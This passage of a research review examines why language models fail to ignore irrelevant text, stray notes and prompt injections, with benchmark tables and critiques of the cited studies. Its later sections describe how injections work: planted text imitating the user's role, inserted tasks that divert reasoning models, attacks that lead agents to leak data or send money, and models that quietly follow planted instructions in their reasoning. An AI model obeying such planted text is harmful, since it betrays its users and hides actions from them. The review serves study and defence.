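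It is unclear how many of the small models' failures come from habit, because a model that does not understand "answer incorrectly" would also give the right answer. The study did not test, as a control, an equally complicated instruction with no familiar task to compete with it, so the failure rate does not strictly measure interference. Farajidizaji and Raina also turned off the reasoning trace, so the models had to work out the right answer and depart from it without writing out any intermediate steps.

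*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tested larger models on 1,012 questions in Chinese and English that reverse the conventions of instruction tuning, such as requests for code without comments, deliberately wrong answers, or advice without bullet points or paragraph breaks. OpenAI's o3 did best on the English questions, with 75.7 per cent. Reasoning helped overall. The version of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a reasoning trace scored 54.2 per cent, and the version without one scored 40.3 per cent.

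A good overall score did not mean that a model could override every convention:

| Score (%) on English questions | Code without comments | Deliberately wrong answers | Unusual formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 80 | 90 | 47 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 85 | 22 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72 | 0 | 30 |

These differences make it hard to treat resistance to trained habits as one general ability. DeepSeek-V3.1 could leave out comments, which suggests that its complete failure to give wrong answers when instructed to has a more specific cause, such as training that discourages false statements. Models also sometimes produce individual words that their instructions forbid.

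### Do larger models have stronger habits?

In the study of Qwen3.5 models, larger ones were mostly better at departing from the usual task. Earlier research had found cases of the opposite. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which language models did worse as they grew. As McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report, it attracted 99 entries, of which 11 won third prizes and none won a higher one. The organisers proposed four causes for the winning results:

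- **Strong prior:** the model prefers a memorised sequence to what the prompt asks for.
- **Unwanted imitation:** it copies common mistakes from its training text, such as faulty logic.
- **Distractor task:** it does an easier, similar task, such as answering a question as though the word "not" were missing.
- **Spurious few-shot:** the examples in the prompt are correct but also fit a misleading pattern.

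A "distractor task" here is a task that the model does by mistake, rather than irrelevant text in its context. The first cause is the closest to a habit overriding an instruction, and two of the winning tasks illustrate it. A Memo Trap item asks for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", so the model must avoid the usual "fonder". Some Redefine items set π to 462 and ask for its first digit, which is then 4 instead of 3.

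In most model families, accuracy on Memo Trap fell steadily as the models got larger. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. On Redefine, the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to Google's PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters.

| PaLM accuracy (%), where guessing gives 50 | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
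|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Memo Trap, with a worked example and reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Redefine, with a worked example and reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |

Without reasoning, the model's answer was whichever of two options it gave the higher probability. Accuracy on Memo Trap is therefore the share of cases in which the score S is above zero. The largest PaLM favoured the familiar ending about 60 per cent of the time, so the habit usually changed the answer. A famous quotation gives much more support to its usual ending than the single word "doctor" gives to "hospital", and this PaLM had no instruction tuning. Either difference could explain why the model followed the habit here. Some of these answers may not be real errors, since a model could begin with "fonder" and still go on to end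 the quotation with "heavy", as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge.

On six of the 11 tasks, including Memo Trap, PaLM's accuracy fell and then recovered as the model grew. Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the easier one, medium-sized models can do only the easier one, and large models can ignore the easier one. This fits the smallest PaLM's near-chance score on Memo Trap, since a model that has not memorized a quotation has no tendency to give its usual ending. It fits Redefine less well, because the smallest model scored well above chance on that task and accuracy kept falling through the largest model.

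Larger models also did worse in other redefinition tests. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) swapped the names of two built-in Python functions, and large models preferred code that used the names in their ordinary sense. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) gave physical constants and units of measurement new values. Larger models performed worse and were more confident in their wrong answers, and changing the prompt did not stop models from relying on the memorised values.

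These results need not contradict the improvement with size in Qwen3.5. Larger models memorise more quotations and constants, so the habits that compete with the instruction may grow stronger. But even the smallest Qwen3.5 persistently chose the correct option in a test, so further growth could mainly improve the model's ability to act on the instruction in that task. This explanation would also fit the results for the base and instruction-tuned models in the doctor study, but nobody has tested it directly across all these tasks.

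Instruction tuning can also strengthen a habit. In another Prize task, Resisting Correction, the model had to copy sentences exactly, including any mistakes. Larger models were more likely to correct the mistakes, and McKenzie and colleagues found that this trend was stronger in some instruction-tuned families. Tuning probably rewards good spelling far more often than it rewards copying bad spelling exactly.

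Models from 2025 no longer showed a general decline on the Prize tasks when they reasoned for longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) varied the length of the reasoning trace for Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On Resisting Correction, all three improved with longer reasoning. On Redefine, Claude improved and the other two stayed about the same. On Memo Trap, o3 and o4-mini improved, but Claude did worse with reasoning than without it, although longer traces caused no further decline. Claude may have written out the famous quotation while reasoning and so put the familiar ending into its context, but the experiment did not test this.

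## How much harm does irrelevant text do?

In the tests of redefined words and famous quotations, the wrong answer came from the model's training. A distractor comes from the context instead, and it may not suggest any particular answer. The measured harm ranges from almost nothing to the loss of more than half of a model's accuracy, depending partly on how closely the distractor resembles the task.

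### One extra sentence in a sum

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) made arithmetic word problems harder by adding an irrelevant sentence just before the question. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The answer is 24. The added sentence was that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica.

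The study started with 100 school problems that at least one of its prompting methods could solve, and tested OpenAI's Codex on 4,000 altered versions of them. When it wrote out its working, Codex solved 95 per cent of the original problems and 72 per cent of the altered ones. It solved every altered version in the sample for only 6 per cent of the problems.

Some of this loss may not come from distraction. The original problems had no extra sentence, and the selection favoured problems that the model already got right, so any change to the wording could have lowered the score. Comparing off-topic with on-topic sentences gives a rough control. Codex scored 81 per cent when the extra sentence was off-topic, such as one giving somebody's shoe size, and 63 per cent when it was on the same subject as the problem. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026)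 describes a stricter control, which compares two extra clauses of equal length that contain the same numbers, one tempting and the other a neutral description.

Models from 2025 still had trouble with harder problems of this kind. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems from a network of related quantities, which let them insert as many as 15 irrelevant statements without changing the solution. On five-step problems, increasing the irrelevant statements from one to 15 cut GPT-4.1's score from 26 to 2 per cent and Grok-3-Beta's from 43 to 19 per cent. These scores count a solution only if every step was correct, and accuracy on final answers fell less.

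### Documents, old chats and decoys

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, ran a much broader test. They took 2,766 questions from 11 existing benchmarks and put one of three kinds of distractor before each question:

- random documents on other subjects
- random chat history, taken from other people's conversations with a chatbot
- hard negatives, which resemble the question but don't help to answer it

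Some of the benchmarks already included hard negatives, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro generated the rest. Most distractors were more than 12,000 tokens long. The models had to answer questions from supplied documents, solve reasoning problems in mathematics, science and logic, answer multiple-choice questions about social bias and their own attitudes, and use software tools to handle customer service tasks.

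| Average score (%) over 11 benchmarks | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 63.5 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 62.7 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 40.3 |
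| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

These are ordinary averages of the published scores. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which a single very low score drags down, and report losses of up to 80 per cent. The 80 per cent loss was the weakest model's, and was due in large part to one customer service test on which its score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Its ordinary average fell by 45 per cent.

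The losses varied widely across tasks. With hard negatives, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 87 to 37 per cent on Musique, which requires combining facts from several passages, but only from 88 to 83 per cent on competition mathematics.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that random text alone can make a model misaligned, but their table lists the results they cite as evidence under hard negatives. With hard negatives, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, fell from 94 to 60.5 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 93 to 33.7. With random documents, the two models scored 90 and 87 per cent.

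Some of the hard negatives may not have been irrelevant. One BBQ item mentions two parents who refused to sign a permission slip and asks which of them strictly obeys their husband. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. A model that got this wrong reasoned from a story in the distractor in which the mother accepts her husband's view. If the model described the story accurately, the distractor contained evidence relevant to the question, and counting the answer as an error overstates the harm done by irrelevant text.

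The order of the context mattered too. Putting the chat history after the question caused the largest drop, because models tended to answer the last message in the history. For documents, the explanation in *Lost in the Noise* is contradictory. Lee and colleagues report losses when the documents came before the question, but suggest that the model lost track of the question while reading them, which would require the question to come first. They recommend putting the question last.

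Larger models were more robust, but the gains leveled off. Among six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, robustness improved most clearly between 4 and 8 billion, and the models with 14 and 32 billion did almost equally well. Giving models tools such as search and a calculator raised their scores when there were no distractors but lowered them when there were. Lee and colleagues think that the models relied too readily on the misleading material and carried the resulting errors from one step to the next.

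### A reward for finding the useful text

Lee and colleagues tried to make three open models more robust by training them on a new set of questions, some with distractors, helpful hints or both. They compared supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

The usual reward depends only on the final answer. A model can earn it by recalling the answer from its training, without separating the useful text from the rest. The Rationale-Aware Reward, or RARE, adds a reward for that separation. The model copies or paraphrases the useful text in a marked part of its reasoning trace. A second model then compares this passage with the known hint to determine whether it earns the reward.

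| Average score (%) with hard negatives | Before training | Supervised training | Reward for the answer only | With RARE added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.8 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.3 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

These are again ordinary averages. In the two smaller models, most of the gain came from reinforcement learning with the usual reward, and RARE added two or three points. The largest model gained little from either. The DeepSeek model recovered about 16 of the 22 points it had lost with hard negatives, but some of this is general improvement, because training with RARE also raised scores without distractors.

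Lee and colleagues report a much larger gain, 55 per cent, for Qwen3-4B with random documents, but the average behind it appears to be wrong. The harmonic mean of the 11 scores is about 45, not 55.5, which reduces the gain to 25 per cent.

### Why should resemblance matter?

A distractor can do harm by taking attention weight away from the relevant text and by containing something the model could mistake for the answer. A passage on the same subject as the question can do both, while an unrelated passage should do little of either, except by making the context longer.

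Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, derived the effect on attention from the softmax formula. Suppose that a share p of the distracting text resembles the question and the rest is unrelated. Leaving out a small term for the question and instructions, the passage with the answer keeps this share of the weight:

weight on the answer passage = 1 ÷ (1 + (1 − p)a + pb)

Here a is the ratio of the distracting text's weight to the answer passage's weight when all the distracting text is unrelated to the question, and b is the same ratio when all of it resembles the question. Similar text gets higher scores, and softmax exaggerates the difference, so b is much larger than a. With a = 1 and b = 50, for example, the answer passage keeps 50 per cent of the weight when none of the distracting text is similar, 14 per cent when a tenth of it is, and 2 per cent when all of it is, so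 most of the loss comes from the first few similar passages.

Accuracy followed a comparable curve in their experiments. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with Wikipedia passages that a keyword search had matched to the question, mixed with random passages or a few repeated filler sentences. On one set of questions, 58 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss in accuracy occurred as the share of matched passages among the distractors rose from zero to a tenth. Removing matched passages helped little until almost all of them were gone.

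In most other results, similar text also does more harm. Hard negatives lowered the average score of all seven models in *Lost in the Noise* more than random documents did. Lee and colleagues sorted distractors by their similarity to the question and found that accuracy fell and reasoning traces grew longer as similarity rose. Some individual tests were exceptions. On one set of document questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 63 per cent with hard negatives but 41 per cent with random documents.

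*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) matched the distractors for length and found a much smaller difference. It asked 270 questions about long documents and added two or four other documents, either on the same topic or chosen at random. With four additions, the score of OpenAI's gpt-5-mini fell from 76 per cent to 71 per cent when the documents were similar and to 75 per cent when they were random. This gap was statistically significant once the researchers pooled the results for two and four additions. The other two models showed no consistent pattern. Grok-4.3 did slightly better with two similar documents than with two random ones, and gemini-3.5-flash did slightly better with four similar documents than with four random ones.

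The harm also depends on how the irrelevant text resembles the right answer. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues asked models to look up one fact among 300 records, keeping the total length constant. Claude Sonnet 4 made no errors when the other records were unrelated, gave different information on the same subject, or had names that shared a surname with the right one. It scored 89 per cent when they had the same format as the right record but were about somebody or something else. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern with smaller losses, though only Claude's drop was statistically significant. The harm seems to come from having many candidate answers of the right form. An outdated value would then be especially easy to confuse with the current one, because it also has the right name.

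Irrelevant text on a similar subject can even help. Llama-3.1-8B tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" or "football". According to *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), adding a sentence about the main language of Russia steered it towards "Spanish", because the sentence made clear what kind of answer was expected. Text on an unrelated subject can still do harm. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) describes attention operations through which irrelevant sentences lower the right answer's score, whether or not their subject is close to the question's.

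### Are newer models harder to distract?

Some recent models now lose almost no accuracy on average when the irrelevant text shares nothing with the question. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. Average accuracy on each benchmark changed by at most 0.9 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-5.5 and 2.1 points for gpt-5.4.

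These averages hide changes in both directions. For each question i, Zhang and colleagues calculated:

Δᵢ = accuracy with the made-up words − accuracy without them

They then averaged the absolute size of Δᵢ so that gains and losses could not cancel out. They ran each question 20 times in each condition and subtracted the change they would expect from chance. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, gpt-5.4's accuracy fell by only 2.1 points overall, but its accuracy on each question changed by an average of 4.6 points. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, accuracy fell by 26 points for gpt-5.4 and 10 points for gpt-5.5.

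Irrelevant text affected different questions in different models, with an average correlation between models of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. So the harm can't come mainly from some questions being easier to disrupt than others. Changes were somewhat larger when the model was already unsure of its answer.

Results are mixed for irrelevant text that looks more relevant. When Luo and colleagues added documents, the largest drop was about six points, for grok-4.3. *QMFOL* (2026) reports that in logic puzzles with up to 20 distractors, GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort and Gemini-3.1-Pro declined less than most other models. Most of the open models in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules. Qwen3.5-9B made no errors even with 128, while a larger reasoning model, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, fell to 65 per cent accuracy with 64.

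Irrelevant text may still greatly reduce the accuracy of models without instruction tuning. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), irrelevant documents cut a base model's factual scores by 30 to 40 per cent compared with answering from memory. Training on questions accompanied by irrelevant text reduced the loss to 10 per cent.

The losses have probably shrunk in the strongest models, but the tests are too different to show by how much. Codex's score fell 23 points when the added sentences were often about the problem's own subject, while the irrelevant text in gpt-5.5's test was made-up words. None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026.

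### What does a distracted answer look like?

A distracted model may use the distractor's content, lose track of its own work, refuse to answer, or hedge. Using the distractor's content most resembles a Stroop error, because the model takes its answer from material it should ignore.

One of Shi and colleagues' problems produced two of these failures. Maria pays 8 dollars for a bar of soap that lasts two months, so a year's supply costs 48 dollars. The distractor is a sentence about her neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. With one prompting method, Codex wrote that Maria buys soap every ten months and arrived at 960 dollars. With another, it ignored the ten months but also ignored that each bar lasts two months, and answered 96 dollars.

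Models often use the distractor when it contains a ready-made answer. Ghaffari and colleagues hid a fact in passages from a novel, along with similar sentences that gave other values. GPT-4o made six errors in 40 trials, each time giving one of the other values. Reasoning can also bring a distractor into the answer. According to *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), models trained to reason mentioned the distractor in their wrong answers more often than the models they were built from.

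Made-up words contain no information that a model could mistakenly use in its answer, so the errors they cause must have another source. Zhang and colleagues examined the questions on which gpt-5.4's accuracy fell by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 62 per cent of the new errors were calculation mistakes, and only 6 per cent came from solving the wrong problem.

When a model loses track of its task, a habitual response may also take over. In one BBQ item, a lawyer and a bartender discuss how they ended up in their jobs, and the question is who did very well in high school. Without a distractor, a model answered that it could not tell. After a set of random documents, it chose the lawyer, reasoning that this fitted the usual stereotype and mentioning nothing from the documents. This resembles the behavior of Cohen and colleagues' network when the instruction had less support, although a single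 example can't establish that the cause is the same.

Refusing and hedging seem less common. GPT-4o never refused in the experiment with the novel, and on BBQ, where the right answer is often that there isn't enough information, distractors made models less likely to give that answer. Lee and colleagues found some extra refusals when they tested harmful requests disguised to get around safety training. Gemini-2.5-Pro refused 38 per cent of these requests on their own and 49 per cent after random documents, but gpt-oss-120b's rate fell from 82 to 76 per cent. Refusals of harmless requests stayed about the same or fell, so the distractors did not make the models more cautious in general.

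## Why do models obey instructions found in their material?

Distractors can interfere with a model's answer even when they contain no request. Stray instructions and prompt injections may be harder to ignore because they also contain a request for the model to do something.

### Notes left behind in a document

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, built a benchmark of stray instructions called DistractionIF. Each item combines one real instruction with a text that contains three stray ones. The real instruction might be to translate the text, extract names and dates from it, or arrange its data in a table. The stray ones look like editors' comments, to-do notes, forwarded remarks or fragments of a web page's menus, and might specify a file format, a word limit or a pessimistic tone. The model should follow only the real instruction.

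To make an item, the researchers drew one of 13 tasks and three of about 40 kinds of stray instruction. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then wrote a text of about 500 Chinese characters around them, together with a correct answer and five questions for marking. The items come in three layouts:

- **Single-turn:** one user message contains both the instruction and the text.
- **Multi-turn:** the user pastes the text, the model asks what to do with it, and the user then gives the instruction.
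- **System prompt:** the developer's system prompt contains the instruction, and the user's message contains the text.

OpenAI's GPT-4o marked each answer on five pass-or-fail criteria, with one for doing the task, one for each stray instruction, and one for the format. An answer had to meet all five, so a small difference on each criterion produces a larger difference in the overall pass rate. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one 92 per cent of the time would pass 66 per cent of the items, while a model that met each one 82 per cent of the time would pass 37 per cent.

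Without a reasoning trace, the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, passed 65.97 per cent of items on average over the three layouts, while the largest, with 235 billion, passed 37.6 per cent. Scores fell as model size increased in all three layouts. However, this trend comes from one family of models. The leading commercial models in the test, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally did better, although none avoided the problem entirely. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily more prone to the problem.

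Reasoning lowered the scores of the dense Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters and used all of them for every token. It raised the scores of three mixture-of-experts Qwen3 models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Su and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps once a model is large enough and has this architecture. Size can't be the whole explanation, because one of the three has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time, fewer than the largest dense model on either count. The researchers acknowledge that they had no dense models of equal size to compare with the largest mixture-of-experts ones.

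The right answer is also debatable for some items. A user who asks a model to polish a draft containing the note "keep this under 200 words" may well want the model to follow it. At the other extreme, a few of the stray instructions include a claim to the highest priority or a command to ignore everything above them. Few people leave a document with such remarks in it by accident, and the remarks are hard to distinguish from prompt injections.

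### Do small models resist the notes or miss them?

A model can pass an item because it recognises that a note isn't meant for it, or because it doesn't recognise the note as a request. Su and colleagues' explanation is closer to the second. They think small models process the whole text as one block, while larger ones look for structure, pick out what seems to be the main text, and treat the remarks around it as requirements.

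The effect of reasoning on the dense models fits this explanation. Writing a reasoning trace gives a model more chances to notice the notes, which should hurt a model that had been overlooking them more than one that had already recognised them as irrelevant. The smallest model can't have missed every instruction, though, because it had to do the real task to pass. It may have followed the clear request and missed the inconspicuous ones. The marking may also have been lenient about quality, since GPT-4o was instructed mainly to check whether the model had obeyed the notes.

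Two further conditions would help to settle the question. The first would be otherwise identical but leave out the notes, to show how often each model fails for other reasons. In the second, the user would make the same requests openly. If the smallest model could not produce a certain format when the user asked for it, its failure to produce that format when a stray note asked for it would not show that it had resisted the note. A similar problem arose in the conflict tasks of Wang and colleagues, where small models guessed and larger ones tended to choose the misleading option.

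Su and colleagues looked for the cause of the decline in the probabilities that models assign to good and bad answers. They used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens in the text. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. The researchers took 131 items on which the largest Qwen3 had failed badly. They used each of the six dense models to measure the perplexity of those failed answers and of Gemini's correct ones. The ratio of the two is meant to show how strongly a model favours the correct answer.

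| Mean perplexity by number of parameters | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, by Gemini | 5.33 | 5.98 | 4.85 | 4.00 | 3.37 | 2.85 |
| Failed answer, by the largest Qwen3 | 11.96 | 15.27 | 8.77 | 5.80 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| Ratio of failed to correct | 2.24 | 2.55 | 1.81 | 1.45 | 1.32 | 1.30 |
| The model's own answer | 1.76 | 1.61 | 1.53 | 1.61 | 1.58 | 1.80 |

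The ratio falls from 1.7 billion parameters onwards, and Su and colleagues conclude that models become less able to tell the two kinds of answer apart as they grow. But the largest Qwen3 model wrote every failed answer, and a Google model wrote every correct one. Larger Qwen3 models may just be better at predicting the largest one's writing, whether or not it is correct. Correct answers from that same model would have made a fairer comparison. Another reason for caution is that neither text in the comparison was much like what the models would have written, since every model's own answers had a perplexity below 2 (last row).

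### Training a model to leave the notes alone

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 new single-turn items using group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning that favours answers scoring above the average of several attempts at the same prompt. Each answer's reward was the share of the five criteria it met.

| Qwen3-8B score (%) | Before training | After training |
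|---|---|---|
| DistractionIF, single-turn | 54.0 | 66.0 |
| DistractionIF, multi-turn | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| DistractionIF, system prompt | 60.0 | 75.5 |
| IFBench (general instruction following) | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| IFEval (general instruction following) | 82.1 | 83.0 |

The largest gain, 15.5 points, came in a layout that the training had not included, so the improvement carries over to other layouts. General instruction following barely changed, so the model did not improve simply by getting better at instructions of every kind. However, the training and test items came from the same generator and the same list of stray instructions, so it is unclear whether the improvement extends to unfamiliar kinds of notes.

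The effect of training also weakens the case for perplexity as the cause. The trained model averaged about 69 per cent over the three layouts, compared with 66 for the smallest Qwen3, but its perplexity ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51, far below the smallest model's 2.24. If the ratio determined how well a model resists stray instructions, the trained model should still have scored well below the smallest Qwen3.

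### Mistaking who is speaking

Planted instructions often reach a model through a source with little authority, such as a web page retrieved by a search tool. A role tag marks the page as tool output, so a model that follows the instruction hierarchy should not obey instructions in it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models often go by how a text sounds instead of by its tag, and so give a planted instruction the user's authority when it sounds like the user.

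Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model could resist such an order. It could register that the text came from a web page, which would work for any wording. Or it could recognise a type of attack it had met in training, which would leave it exposed to new types. Behaviour alone can't always separate the two, so they developed a way to measure what role a model internally assigns to each piece of text. They call this a role probe:

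1. Take passages of ordinary web text that are not part of any conversation.
2. Put each passage inside the tags for five roles in turn: system prompt, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer, and tool output.
3. Record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token.
4. Train a simple classifier to work out from those numbers which tag surrounded the passage.

Since the wording is identical under all five tags, the classifier can only learn what the tag does to the activations. Researchers can then apply the classifier to other text, where it gives each token a probability for each role.

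In one test, Ye and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags in place, the tokens of the model's reasoning averaged 85 per cent on the probe's scale for reasoning, while the user's words scored 3 per cent and the final answer 5 per cent. This showed that the probe worked on real conversation. They then removed all the tags, and the reasoning still scored 83 per cent. When they tagged the entire conversation as coming from the user, the reasoning scored 85 per cent as reasoning and only 2 per cent as user text.

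The same happened with text that sounded like a user but carried a tool tag, as in a typical injection. In three models, the probe gave such text a 79 to 88 per cent probability of being the user's and a 9 to 18 per cent probability of being tool output.

Models may obey instructions in their material because of how they are trained. In normal conversations, tag and style nearly always agree. Text with a user tag contains questions and requests, and text with a reasoning tag contains analysis. A model can learn to respond appropriately by relying on either cue, so it rarely has to learn which one to follow when they disagree, as they do in an injection.

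The probe's results don't prove that the model has lost the information in the tag. Probabilities for the five roles must add up to one, so a strong signal from the style can push the true role's score close to zero even if the model still represents that role. The probe was also trained on text in which style gave no clue to the role. A second probe, trained on text whose style and tag disagreed, might find a separate record of the tag elsewhere in the activations. Ye and colleagues' claim that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model therefore goes further than this evidence supports.

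The evidence linking confusion to behaviour is more convincing. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak private data, the success rate rose almost steadily with the confusion that the probe measured, from 2 per cent in the group of attempts with the least confusion to 70 per cent in the group with the most. The probe measured confusion before the model had written any tokens, so the measurement could not simply reflect what the model went on to do.

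This is still a correlation, and a text that sounds more like a user may also be a clearer or more forceful order. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues changed the style directly, comparing attack texts that imitated a trusted role with rephrased versions that made the same argument without the imitation. Rephrasing reduced the attacks' success rate from 61 to 10 per cent. It may have changed more than the apparent speaker, but the request stayed the same, so the difference is hard to attribute to what the text asked for.

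If role confusion is the cause, obeying an injection is a different kind of error from reading the word in a Stroop test. Someone who says "green" when shown the word "green" in red ink knows that only the ink color counts but fails to suppress the habitual answer. A model that represents a planted instruction as the user's request makes its mistake earlier, when it identifies the source of the text. Given that mistake, obeying is the right response, because the model is meant to carry out the user's requests. A better ability to suppress strong responses would not help unless the model also knew when to use it, which would require better information about where the text came from.

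Habit may still contribute. Training to follow instructions explains why the model acts on the order at all, and its error about the speaker explains why it does so in this case. Even a model that identifies the speaker correctly can then fail to apply the hierarchy. One way to separate the explanations would be to ask the model where an order came from as well as observing whether it obeys. A model that correctly named the web page and obeyed anyway would have failed to control its response. A shift of attention towards the planted text would be compatible with either explanation.

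Role confusion in this strict sense can't explain the results on DistractionIF. In all three layouts, the stray instructions are part of a user message, so the user tag on them is correct. To pass, the model has to work out that a user can send words without meaning them as a request. This is also a judgement about whose instruction it is, but no role tag could settle it.

### When the planted text is a task of its own

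Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, tested planted text that contains a whole exercise unrelated to the real task. The exercises included simple arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming problems and logic puzzles. For comparison, they also tested ordinary injected commands without an exercise. The table gives results for general-knowledge questions.

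| Accuracy (%) | Nothing inserted | Arithmetic | Competition mathematics | Programming | Command only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.0 | 89.9 | 88.2 | 87.2 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 63.2 | 49.4 | 45.2 | 17.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.3 | 16.8 | 17.8 | 23.1 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | under 1 | 3.5 | 12.8 | 1.6 |
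| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 74.9 | 2.8 | 11.3 | 13.3 | 13.1 |

The abstract reports a loss of accuracy of up to 60 per cent, but DeepSeek-R1 lost at least 88 percentage points. That left it below the 25 per cent or so it would have scored by guessing among four options, so it must mostly have done something other than answer the question. A later version of the same model lost about 19 points when Lee and colleagues added misleading documents that contained no instructions. The tests differ in other ways too, but DeepSeek-R1's near-total loss is much easier to explain if the model had switched to another task.

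On these questions, the exercise itself often made little difference. In most of the models, a bare command, simple arithmetic and competition mathematics all did about the same damage, so obeying the inserted text was apparently enough to ruin the answer. The results differed in tests of tool use, where commands alone lowered DeepSeek-R1's score only from 49.8 to 46.2 per cent, while programming problems lowered it to 9.2 per cent. Qwen3-8B stayed at about 55 per cent with commands alone and fell to 36 per cent with programming problems. In those cases, solving the exercise must have added to the harm.

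The models were especially unreliable when asked to judge which of two answers was better. Four of the six scored below 5 per cent with every kind of insertion, while Claude fell only from 85 to about 80 per cent. This could matter to developers who use one model to assess another, because the assessed text can contain instructions to the assessor. Some models also followed the inserted instruction in their reasoning trace without mentioning it in their answer, so a user who saw only the answer would have had no warning.

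As on DistractionIF, the smaller Qwen3 model usually did better than the larger one, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Zhang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can make models easier to divert. Further training on examples of these attacks improved robustness by more than 50 points in some of the hardest cases.

### How often do injections succeed now?

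The models in that study date from early 2025, and developers have since trained models much more specifically to resist injections. Recent figures appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests. One of several tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, uses 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they had worked against many models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer. An attack succeeds if the agent takes a harmful action, such as leaking data or sending money.

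On this fixed collection, 0.1 per cent of first attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 1.0 per cent, compared with 24 to 53 per cent for most models from other developers. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 8.5 per cent for Astra on a nearly identical collection, down from 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison between the two companies is only approximate, because OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic left out its protections against injection but kept other safety filters.

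Fable 5.1's results looked very different when the attacks were less familiar or when an automated attacker had trained on the test scenarios:

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts with injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer, trained attacker | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% |
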